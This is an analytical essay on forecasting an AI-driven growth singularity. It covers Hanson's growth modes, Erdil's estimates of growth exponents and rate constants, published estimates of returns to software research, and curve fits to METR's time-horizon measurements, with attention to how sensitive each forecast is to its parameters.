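A new exponential mode could arrive much more abruptly. In Hanson's illustration, a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6%. If the economy normally grows 4% a year, that adds about a quarter of a percentage point, which would be easy to mistake for a good year. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between 2 million BCE and 2040.

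Even that timetable assumes the new mode complements industry as strongly as industry complemented farming. In that case, the new mode's weight in overall growth would take about three years to rise from 10% to 90%. If it instead replaced industry as sharply as farming replaced hunting, that rise would take six weeks.

World output would therefore give little warning of a new growth mode. Hanson suggests looking for small parts of the economy that already grow at the new speed. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output took around a century to double at that time, but the whole economy later reached the journals' doubling time. A sector that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow from a millionth of the economy to 1% in about seven months, so observers would have to watch it closely. In Christiano's slower example for AI, an automated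 sector doubles every one to two years. It adds about five percentage points to yearly growth when it reaches a tenth of the economy, and about ten points one or two years after that.

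## Carrying a historical exponent over to AI

Fits to world history provide a growth exponent but not an estimate of how fast AI would grow. In a 2022 Metaculus essay, Ege Erdil, later a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to estimate that speed by taking the exponent B from world history and estimating only the rate constant k from AI data.

He argued that because B has no units, many intelligent systems that can improve themselves might share the same B, even if some were much faster than others. He set B at 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate, and thought values above 1 were hard to defend because no singularity has happened yet. That check is weaker than it looks, because the limit it puts on B depends on the assumed early growth rate. If output was growing 0.1% a year in 1 CE, as he supposed, any B above 0.495 would have put the singularity before 2022. If it was growing 0.05% a year, B could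 be as high as 0.99.

### The rate constant

While people do the research, Erdil assumed, AI's yearly output x rises at a speed that depends only on the resources f invested in improving it:

dx/dt = k f^(1+B)

Once AI can replace human effort, its own output adds to those resources:

dx/dt = k (x + f)^(1+B)

Because k is the same in both equations, a forecaster can measure it before takeoff and use it afterwards. AI revenue rose from about $50 billion in 2021 to $60 billion in 2022, an increase equal to 0.0001 of gross world product, which was about $100 trillion. Investment in AI was about $100 billion, or 0.001 of gross world product. Dividing 0.0001 by 0.001^1.5 gives a k of about 3. The eight-month forecast described earlier uses this value and assumes that all of world output goes into AI from the day AI can replace people. Erdil put the matching constant for human civilization at about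 0.05, so AI is roughly 60 times faster by this estimate.

Most of that speed comes from the exponent. The AI figures show only that $10 of investment accompanied $1 of extra yearly revenue. With B at 0, an economy that invested all its output at that rate of return would grow 10% a year. With B at 0.5, increasing investment a thousandfold also multiplies the return on each dollar by about 32, which raises growth from 10% a year to more than 300%.

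The estimate of k is also very sensitive to the investment figure, with an elasticity of −1.5. Erdil's sources put total AI investment at $77.5 billion in 2021 and funding for AI startups at over $75 billion in 2020, but he thought companies had spent only $1 billion to $10 billion on training large models in 2021. Using $10 billion instead of $100 billion raises k about thirtyfold, to 100, and shortens the time to blow-up from eight months to one week.

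The revenue figure matters less. The research firm Gartner (2021) forecast AI software revenue of $62.5 billion for 2022, up 21.3% on 2021. Using its unrounded figures shortens the time to blow-up from eight months to seven. But Gartner counted applications with AI embedded in them, a much wider category than systems at the frontier of research. If the right revenue and investment figures were both a tenth of Erdil's, the blow-up would come after about two and a half months.

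Two years of such figures would, in principle, be enough to calculate B without historical data. The growth rates in Erdil's sources imply that AI revenue rose by about $6.4 billion in 2021 and would rise by $11 billion in 2022. One of those sources put investment at $36 billion in 2020 and $77.5 billion in 2021. These figures imply a B of about −0.3, which means no blow-up. Replacing the $36 billion with the startup figure of $75 billion gives a B above 15. The data available in 2022 couldn't determine the exponent, so Erdil had to borrow one or guess.

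### The simulated dates

Erdil then replaced each constant with a probability distribution. The last column of the table covers one standard deviation either side of the median.

| Quantity | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| k | 3 | 1 to 9 |
| World output when AI can replace people, relative to 2022 | 90 times | 7 to 1,100 times |
| Share of output spent on improving AI | 6.7% | 2.2% to 20% |

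Sampling from these gave a median blow-up time of three months, with a quarter of the results below one month and a quarter above one year.

The three-month figure depends on the 90 in the third row. World output would take more than 120 years to grow 90-fold at the 2000–2019 rate of 3.6% a year. When Erdil instead used the arrival dates that Metaculus forecasters expected, AI would arrive in a smaller economy, and the quartiles became four months, one year and three years.

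Expected arrival dates have since moved much closer. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites an aggregate of forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold that gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. World output in 2030 would be only about a third larger than in 2022, and Erdil's other medians would then put the blow-up 27 months after AGI. His three-month figure is therefore inconsistent with a 2030 arrival if those medians are kept.

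The simulation also draws B and k independently, although raising B from 0.5 to 0.6 doubles the k estimated from the same AI data. Making k depend on B in this way, while keeping Erdil's spread for the remaining error in k, widens the middle half of the results from about 1–11 months to about 0.8–13 months.

That is a modest change, because uncertainty about the size of the economy dominates the total. B's share of the variance in the logarithm of the blow-up time changes more, rising from about 7% with independent draws to more than a quarter with the link restored. Someone using the original simulation to decide what to research next would wrongly conclude that B was hardly worth studying.

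### Objections on costs and parallel computing

In a comment on the essay, one reader disputed Erdil's estimate of the cost of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Erdil had multiplied the cost of the final training run by 10 to 100 to allow for earlier research, which gave a total of $100 million to $1 billion. The reader put the total at around $20 million, because OpenAI had used a series of tiny models to predict how a large one would perform and then trained the large one only once. The reader considered a multiplier of two or three more realistic, which would put GPT-3's revenue well above its cost.

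Erdil replied that $20 million would pay a team of 100 for only about 120 days each, which seemed too little to him, and that a factor of three wouldn't change much anyway. The GPT-3 figures don't enter his calculation of k, which uses investment in the whole field. But a threefold error in that total investment would change k by a factor of five, moving the blow-up from eight months to either six weeks or three and a half years.

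He defended the broad figures by arguing that a project benefits from other people's work in its field, though he conceded that they didn't represent frontier research well. He needed them because figures for a single project can give an implausibly early blow-up. If GPT-3 had turned $20 million of investment into $200 million of yearly revenue within a year, his equation with B at 0.5 would give a k of about 22,000 and a blow-up in 47 minutes.

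Another reader questioned Erdil's claim that human effort was the main bottleneck in making chips, since labor is only 20% to 30% of a modern chip factory's costs. Erdil answered with a standard production function, where output is labor to the power 0.25 times capital to the power 0.75. In this model, labor's share of costs stays at 25% however scarce workers become. With the workforce fixed, ten times the capital yields only 5.6 times the output, and if capital keeps growing, the factory eventually produces too little to replace the equipment that wears out. The reader accepted this. An input's small share of costs is therefore weak evidence that it can't hold back growth.

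The same reader raised Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a program. If 5% of the work has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make the program more than 20 times faster. Erdil agreed that the law applies, but pointed out that researchers had already replaced recurrent neural networks, which process text one step at a time, with transformers, which process it in parallel. He also thought a k only 10 to 100 times civilization's already reflected such obstacles.

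The second reply works only at the scale where he measured k, when investment was a thousandth of world output. The forecast assumes that the return on each dollar rises as investment grows a thousandfold, but delays from sequential work would be most severe at that larger scale.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, extends the objection by arguing that the available tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining research limit how many researchers can usefully work at once. If those tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual models hold. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making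 it accelerate indefinitely. A measurement of k from 2021 can't distinguish these cases, because AI systems weren't yet adding millions of researchers.

### Partial automation

Erdil's two equations describe AI that does none of the research and AI that can do all of it. For the transition he combined them:

dx/dt = k (f + x)^(ρ(1+B)) f^((1−ρ)(1+B))

Here ρ is AI's share of the research process, which rises from 0 to 1. Suppose f stays fixed. Once x is large, its speed is proportional to x^(ρ(1+B)), so growth is hyperbolic only if that power is above 1. The threshold is

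ρ = 1/(1+B)

or two thirds if B is 0.5. It is 71% if B is 0.4 and 63% if B is 0.6.

The next table shows how slowly growth accelerates just above the threshold. B is 0.5, k is 3, f stays at a tenth of world output, and AI's output starts near zero.

| AI's share, ρ | Effective growth exponent | Blow-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.1 years |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 3.0 years |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5.3 years |
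| 0.7 | 0.05 | 21 years |
| 2/3 or less | 0 or below | never |

The share ρ is hard to measure because it is an exponent. It describes how much progress speeds up as AI's contribution grows, not how many tasks AI completes. Anthropic's estimate that AI did 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision is therefore not an estimate of ρ.

The threshold also applies only if f stays fixed. If AI's output pays for more chips and researchers, so that f grows in proportion to x, the two powers add up to 1 + B and growth is hyperbolic at any ρ. Davidson and colleagues include this economic loop in their condition for explosive growth, which is that technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns.

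Erdil had too little data to estimate how ρ would rise, so he tried various paths based on views about when AGI would arrive. For a wide range of settings, AGI could be seen coming a year or two ahead, and the economy grew by 30% to 70% in the year before the singularity. Under a power law with B fixed at 0.5, the economy would be growing at a rate of 200% a year one year before the singularity. A rising AI share therefore makes the earlier growth slower and the final acceleration more abrupt.

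His final forecasts used Christiano's proposed tests for a slow takeoff. He gave a 75% chance that world output would double within eight years before it first doubled within two years, and a 50% chance that it would double within four years before it first doubled within one year. He was 95% confident that AGI would have a big effect on economic growth years before any singularity.

### Whether B should carry over

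B has no units, so rescaling time doesn't change it, but two different systems can still have different values of B. For example, the area of a square rises as the second power of its width and the volume of a cube as the third, and neither exponent has units.

AI-driven growth would be a faster version of historical growth only if every link in the feedback loop sped up by the same factor. Ord notes that the loops that could contribute to AI's self-improvement have generation times ranging from extremely short to decades. Speeding up only the short ones would produce a different process.

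The exponent varies even within one civilization. Roodman fitted the same random model to several samples and measures of output. The table combines each of his exponents with Erdil's AI data, again assuming that all world output goes into AI.

| Source of the exponent | B | Implied k | Blow-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE, yearly data after 1950 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 14 months |
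| World output since 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly data after 1950 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 5 months |
| World output since 1 million BCE, ten-yearly data after 1950 | 0.63 | 7.7 | 2.5 months |
| French output per person | 0.95 | 68 | 6 days |
| World output per person | 1.70 | 12,500 | 25 minutes |

Roodman preferred the estimate in the second row, so rounding his 0.55 down to 0.5 added about three months to Erdil's forecast. The model fits the last two series worse, and Roodman considered it less suitable for them, so the 25-minute figure is no reason for alarm. But AI revenue isn't clearly more like total output than like output per person, and the choice between them greatly affects the forecast.

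Erdil's first equation also applies the exponent to a single year's investment, whereas output in Roodman's equation represents everything a civilization has accumulated, including people, capital and ideas. Doubling annual investment in Erdil's equation therefore makes progress 2.8 times as fast. Trammell points out that doubling every research input doesn't guarantee even twice the progress, because two teams may make the same discovery.

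A better approach is to calculate the exponent from the links in the loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the elasticities along each loop and adds the products. Its loop runs from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to research, whereas Kremer's ran through food and births, so there is no reason to expect the two totals to match. The paper's rough calibration suggests that the AI loop is strengthening but is still too weak to sustain acceleration without growing inputs.

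The historical exponent is easier to defend for a whole economy in which AI can do every job, because output could then increase all the main inputs again, as it did before birth rates fell. Even there, evidence on research gives a lower figure. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, derived an exponent without fitting ancient data:

B = (r + d − 1)/(1/beta + d)

Here r is the returns ratio, lambda/beta, and d measures returns to scale in inputs other than ideas. If d is 1, doubling those inputs doubles output. The value used for r, about 0.32, comes from a study of research productivity across the US economy. If d and lambda are both 1, B is 0.24, and the AI data from 2021 and 2022 then give a k of 0.53 and a blow-up after 7.7 years instead of eight months. If d is 0.8, so that doubling the inputs raises output by 74%, B falls to 0.11 and the blow-up comes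 after about 45 years.

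## Estimating the constants from returns to AI research

The returns ratio of 0.32 in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula describes research across the whole US economy. Most estimates for software are higher, and many are above 1, which would mean that AI systems doing all the research would keep speeding up their own improvement. But the estimates are so uncertain that the same equation can give a blow-up within three months, after nearly eight years, or never.

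### The research production equation

Most models of automated AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology. GovAI's Alan Chan and colleagues leave out computing power and data and write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−beta) E^lambda

where A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software, A^(−beta) E^lambda. Doubling research effort multiplies this rate by 2^lambda, while doubling software quality without adding researchers divides it by 2^beta. If beta is 1, a fixed team makes half as much percentage progress a year once the software is twice as good.

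Once AI does all the research, the workforce grows in proportion to software quality, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k^lambda × A^(1 + lambda − beta)

This is the power law with B = lambda − beta. In terms of the returns ratio, r = lambda/beta,

B = beta(r − 1) = lambda(1 − 1/r)

so growth blows up only if r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, software grows exponentially, and if r is below 1, its growth rate falls over time.

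The value of r determines whether there is a blow-up, but the timing also depends on lambda. With r at 1.39 and software growing at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months, the blow-up comes after 17 months if lambda is 1.4, 23 months if it is 1, and 47 months if it is 0.5.

### How past growth gives r

Suppose software has improved at a steady rate gA while research effort has grown at a steady rate gE. The growth rate of software can stay constant only if the extra effort exactly makes up for improvements getting harder to find, which means that lambda × gE = beta × gA. Therefore

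r = gA/gE

r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. If software quality doubles every year and research effort every two years, r is 2.

Combining this with t_s = 1/(B g0), and assuming that software is still growing at gA when AI takes over the research, gives

t_s = 1/(lambda (gA − gE))

At the handover, research effort stops growing at gE and starts growing at gA, so only the difference between them makes progress accelerate. This difference is hard to measure when it is small relative to the two rates. For example, if lambda is 1, gA is 1.0 a year and gE is 0.9 a year, the blow-up is 10 years away. An error of 0.05 in gA would change that to less than seven years if the true value is 1.05, or 20 years if it is 0.95.

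Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count effort slightly differently, defining r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done in the field doubles. This matches Jones's equation with lambda at 1. It implies that after full automation, each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days.

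Even with r at 0.7, software would get about 30 times better in just under a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the current pace of AI progress from software and hardware together. With r at 0.9 and a first doubling of three days, software would double about 30 times in the first year. So with r below 1, progress can't keep accelerating, but it can still be very fast for a year or two.

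### Published estimates of r

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development had all needed much more research to keep up the same rate of progress. Their r for the US economy was about 0.32, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the analysis. At 0.32, doubling the level of technology takes almost nine times as much cumulative research. Bloom's team measured research in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues note that r is lower when only labor increases, as would happen in a feedback loop with a fixed stock of chips.

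Epoch AI's best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test each proposed change and estimate how many Elo points it adds. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and measured research effort by the number of tests. This gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are normally distributed, the true value has roughly a 13% chance of being above 1.

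Epoch AI also studied four fields for which it had only an average rate of software progress over several years. It started from a broad prior distribution for the constants and updated it on that rate, measuring research effort by the number of authors publishing in the field. The median r was above 1 in all four fields, but none of the results ruled out a value below 1. One data point per field is also too few to check whether the equation fits.

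The table combines these figures with two other estimates discussed below. The last column assumes that lambda is 1 and that software initially grows at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months.

| Field | Central r | Uncertainty | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.32 | – | never |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | never |
| Language models, from OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | – | never |
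| Linear programming | 1.1 | includes 1 | 71 months |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 23 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | includes 1 | 17 months |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | includes 1 | 9 months |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | – | 9 months |

Once r is above about 3, its exact value hardly affects the date. With lambda at 1, B can't exceed 1 however large r is, so the blow-up can't come in less than 6.5 months. Changing r from 1.1 to 1.4 moves the date far more than changing it from 3.5 to 4.

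Epoch AI gives the Stockfish result the most weight because it has the best data. Eth and Davidson consider computer vision more relevant, since the chess algorithms that Epoch AI analyzed don't use deep learning, the method behind current AI. Both points seem right, so forecasters have enough data to estimate r well for computer chess but not for the field they care about.

Eth and Davidson's figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. The typical algorithm has become 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates has grown by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4, which they say to take "with an especially large grain of salt."

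### Estimates for language models

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the single-growth-rate method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of papers as the measure of research effort. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models the 90% interval was 1.07 to 3.21, while the intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both included 1.

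Counting only papers on language models misses work in other fields that improved them. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, uses "residual connections", an idea that owes a lot to computer vision. But counting all vision papers would include much irrelevant work, so it isn't obvious which papers to count. Leaving out relevant research biases the estimate of r only if that research has grown at a different rate from the research counted.

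Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's own inputs between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85 (a rate of 0.693 would mean doubling in a year). They gave computing power about two thirds of the weight in research effort, because it took about two thirds of the money, so total effort grew at about 1.15 a year. Language model software improved at about 1.1 a year, which puts r at 0.96, below the 90% interval from counting papers.

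This measure leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI. Including it would lower gE and raise r. The estimate of r also depends on how fast software has improved. A rate of 1.1 a year means doubling every 7.6 months, but Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, or 1.85 a year. With the same inputs, their figure would raise r from 0.96 to 1.6. If lambda is 1, the model would then blow up after 17 months, whereas with r at 0.96 it would not blow up at all.

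Chan and colleagues give further reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the period these estimates cover, and some software improvements, such as the transformer, give large gains only when there is a lot of computing power for training. An estimate that attributes all of this progress to researchers will be too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better ways of using tools, which could make them too low.

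Eth and Davidson tried to account for these omissions. They thought improvements after initial training could double r, and new capabilities could double it again, so their best guess was about 1 to 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed computing power. Ho and Whitfill's simplest adjustment for fixed computing power is larger. It cuts every estimate to a third of its value, which puts all the central estimates below 1.

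The doublings are the weakest part of Eth and Davidson's estimate. If r rises because people have made more kinds of progress, the effort behind that progress should count too. They support one doubling with an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that post-training work contributes about as much as other algorithmic progress, but they don't adjust research effort. Their final range includes both no blow-up and a blow-up in 13 months (with lambda at 1 and the 4.5-month starting rate).

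### Chan and colleagues' calculation

To get a date, Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields, which gave a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01. B is therefore 0.39, and each doubling of software quality multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, when software is about 370 times better than at the start and what is now a year's progress would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues rounded the 8.5 doublings up to nine and assumed the first would take 4.5 months, which gives their figure of about 17 months.

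Rounding 8.5 doublings up to nine makes little difference because the last doublings are short. Using exactly 8.5 gives 17.1 months. It matters more whether 4.5 months is the actual length of the first doubling or the doubling time implied by the current growth rate, which shortens the time to 15 months.

A lambda of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues list duplicated work as a reason to expect diminishing returns. The estimate may reflect the prior more than the data, because a single growth rate for software helps estimate the ratio of lambda to beta but gives little information about either constant separately.

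The effect of lowering lambda to 1 depends heavily on whether beta or r is held fixed. If beta stays at 1.01, r falls just below 1 and there is no blow-up. If r stays at 1.39, beta must fall to 0.72, and the blow-up comes at 23 months instead of 17. Holding r fixed makes more sense if the data mainly constrain r. Holding beta fixed shows what happens if the estimate of lambda is wrong and the estimate of beta happens to be right.

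### Why small errors matter near r = 1

The next table varies lambda while keeping beta at 1.01 and the starting growth rate at (ln 2)/4.5 a month. Times are in months.

| Lambda | r | B | Software 1,000 times better | Progress ten times as fast | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 (10% higher) | 1.52 | 0.53 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 16 | 15 | 17 |
| 1.26 (10% lower) | 1.25 | 0.25 | 21 | 23 | 26 |
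| 1.12 (20% lower) | 1.11 | 0.11 | 31 | 53 | 59 |
| 1.00 (29% lower) | 0.99 | −0.01 | 46 | never | never |

If lambda is 10% higher than estimated, the blow-up comes four months earlier, and if it is 10% lower, the blow-up comes nine months later. A second 10% reduction adds almost three years to the delay, and if that second reduction is slightly larger, the blow-up never happens.

The blow-up time is 1/((lambda − beta) g0), so its elasticity to lambda is

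−lambda/(lambda − beta) = −r/(r − 1)

A given percentage error in lambda shifts the date more when r is close to 1, because lambda is then much larger than the difference that determines the date. The elasticity is −1.5 when r is 3, −3.6 at Chan and colleagues' central values, −5 when r is 1.25, and about −10 when r is 1.11. Its magnitude grows without limit as r approaches 1.

The elasticity of the blow-up time with respect to beta is 1/(r − 1), or 2.6 at the central values, so a beta 10% higher delays the blow-up from 17 months to 22, and one 20% higher delays it to 35. If the estimates of lambda and beta are both 10% too high, r is still correct and the blow-up comes at 18.5 months. A forecaster who varies the two constants independently will therefore overstate the uncertainty in the timing if the errors in the two estimates tend to move together.

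In practice, the uncertainty in r is much greater than 10%. With beta at 1.01, the blow-up is 32 months away if r is 1.2 and 7 months away if r is 1.9, which are Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. Their 90% interval for language models alone runs from 3 to 93 months, and it is the most favorable of the three intervals to a blow-up.

The assumption that the AI workforce grows in proportion to software quality matters as much as lambda does. It holds if A measures how efficiently AI systems run, since halving the computing power each one needs lets a company run twice as many. But the estimates for computer vision and language models measure training efficiency. Doubling that gives a company a better system for the same money rather than twice as many copies, and nobody knows how many extra researchers the improvement is equivalent to.

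Ho and Whitfill allow for this by making the workforce proportional to some power of A. If a 1% improvement in software adds only 0.9% to the effective workforce, the effect on the blow-up is the same as lowering lambda by 10%, and it comes after 26 months instead of 17. If the improvement adds less than about 0.72%, there is no blow-up. The figure could also be above 1%, because many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one exceptional one.

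Better data on research spending would narrow some of these ranges. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide this spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill think experiments would help more than further analysis of existing data.

### The speed at the start

Chan and colleagues assume that fully automated research begins at today's pace, but their own estimate of the AI workforce suggests it would begin faster. They calculate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. A model uses around 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers if AI systems as good as expert researchers cost about as much to run as current ones. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives 2 million to 200 million,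 compared with the thousands of people who work at frontier companies now.

With a lambda of 1.40, a thousandfold overnight increase in the workforce would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, and software would double in 12 minutes. Nobody proposes this, and Chan and colleagues warn that the equation may not apply to such large amounts of research labor. Economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year.

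Starting at today's pace avoids this absurd result, but it assumes that automation brings no initial jump in speed. Eth and Davidson think automation could shorten the doubling time for software efficiency from about six months to one or two, and they use one month in their examples. With a first doubling of one month and B at 0.39, the blow-up would come after 4.2 months instead of 19. A larger workforce might also have the opposite effect from what the equation implies if progress is soon limited by steps that the extra workers can't speed up.

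Because Trammell's model limits how many researchers can usefully work at once, an r above 1 is not enough to produce an explosion on fixed inputs. It is still necessary, so the model produces no such explosion if software has historically improved more slowly than research effort has grown.

### Several linked sectors

Software can also accelerate when its own r is below 1, if AI improves other things that help software research. Davidson and colleagues model this with several research sectors whose discoveries speed up one another's work. In their model, growth is explosive when this feedback and the economic loop from output to research funding together overcome diminishing returns.

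A simple case with two sectors, software and hardware, shows how this works. Suppose that AI does all software research and that the size of its workforce is proportional to software quality times hardware quality. In hardware research AI does only part of the work, so a 1% larger AI workforce raises research effort by only a%, where a is below 1. Sustained growth of 1% in the AI workforce then leads to growth of r_s% in software quality and a × r_h% in hardware quality, where r_s and r_h are the returns ratios of the two sectors. These improvements enlarge the workforce in turn, so growth blows up if

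r_s + a × r_h > 1

Eth and Davidson cite an r_h of about 5 for AI chips. If a = 0.05, hardware adds 0.25 to the total, and the threshold for software falls from 1 to 0.75, so Stockfish's 0.83 would be enough. But the estimate for chips may be too high, because it includes gains that came from larger factories and more experienced workers rather than from research. If r_h is 3, the total with Stockfish's figure is 0.98 and there is no blow-up.

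Just above the threshold, the blow-up can still be a long way off. Take r_s as 0.83 and r_h as 5, with beta at 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware. If software starts out doubling every 4.5 months and hardware every 20, the blow-up comes after about 33 years when a is 0.05. Raising a to 0.1 brings it forward to nine years. The degree of automation in hardware research, which has no effect in the software-only equation, can therefore change the date by decades. (Even these figures ignore the years it takes to build new chip factories.)

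Davidson and colleagues calibrated their simulation to trends in AI progress, and it reaches a singularity within six years. They find that tasks AI can't yet do need not prevent this, as long as automation spreads quickly enough. Sectors with high returns can contribute a lot even when AI does little of their research, so the 5% automation they assume outside software is weaker support for a slow takeoff than it seems. AI's effect on the speed of hardware research is another constant for forecasters to measure, since it may differ from AI's share of the research tasks.

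## Fitting accelerating curves to measurements of AI progress

Forecasters who can't estimate lambda and beta precisely can skip the research equation and fit a curve directly to measured AI progress. They usually use the time horizon series published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The series goes back only to 2019, and curves that fit it about equally well can differ in whether they blow up at all.

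### METR's time horizons

METR gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of the same ones. For each AI model, it fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. Task lengths reflect the time a new hire who knows nothing about the project would need, so an experienced employee might finish a two-hour task much faster.

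In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that August. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

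The reported doubling time has roughly halved since the first estimate. The August 2025 figures below come from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the January 2026 figures from METR (2026), and the last from Faisal.

| Reported | Period covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | about 7 months |
| August 2025 | 2024 | about 185 days |
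| August 2025 | 2025 so far | about 135 days |
| January 2026, old tasks | since 2024 | 109 days |
| January 2026, new tasks | since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026, longer tasks added | recent models | about 3.6 months |

A fall in the doubling times in the last column may reflect a change in the tasks used to measure them rather than acceleration. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the doubling time fell by 18% with no change in the AI systems. Applying the slope estimator to Greenblatt's two figures gives a B of about 0.25 and a blow-up in mid-2027, but that result depends on a fall of only 27%. The most recent doubling time, about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days reported ten months earlier, so those two figures taken at face value would suggest that growth was slowing down.

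The measurements are least reliable for the newest models, which matter most for detecting acceleration. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if Opus 4.5's estimate of five hours were exact, the doubling time between the two models could have been anything from three weeks to two and a half years. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

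In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues responded with a larger set of tasks, some far longer and some more open-ended. Success on tasks that a computer can check continued to follow an exponential trend, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

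*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number also leaves a fitted blow-up date unchanged. It only changes when the curve reaches a particular level, such as a one-month task.

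ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. If this distortion raised each true horizon to a fixed power, g0 and B would change by reciprocal factors, and the blow-up date, which depends on their product, would not change.

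### How to fit the curves

To fit an exponential, regress the logarithm of the horizon H on time. The slope is the growth rate. For a hyperbola that blows up at the date T, the equation is

H = A/(T − t)^q, where q = 1/B

or, in logarithms,

ln H = ln A − q ln(T − t)

The simplest method is to regress ln H on −ln(T − t) for many values of T and keep the T with the smallest squared error. The slope of that regression is q. As T moves further into the future, the hyperbola approaches an exponential. So if the error keeps shrinking as T increases, the best date is just the latest one tried, and the data contain no evidence of a blow-up.

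Over a short series, hyperbolic and exponential curves are nearly the same. For example, if B is 0.15 and the horizon doubles every four months at the middle of a two-year series, the horizon grows 74-fold over the series, but the hyperbola stays within about 19% of the best-fitting exponential. By comparison, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon spans a factor of 12.

METR found that an exponential fit the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares more curves, including an exponential, a saturating curve and one with a singularity, and concludes that the forecast depends mostly on which shape the analyst already believed in. A position paper, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, fits an S-shaped curve and estimates that growth has already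 started to slow. METR objects that when growth hasn't yet slowed, small changes in the data greatly change the ceiling that such a fit predicts. Time horizons have also continued to rise.

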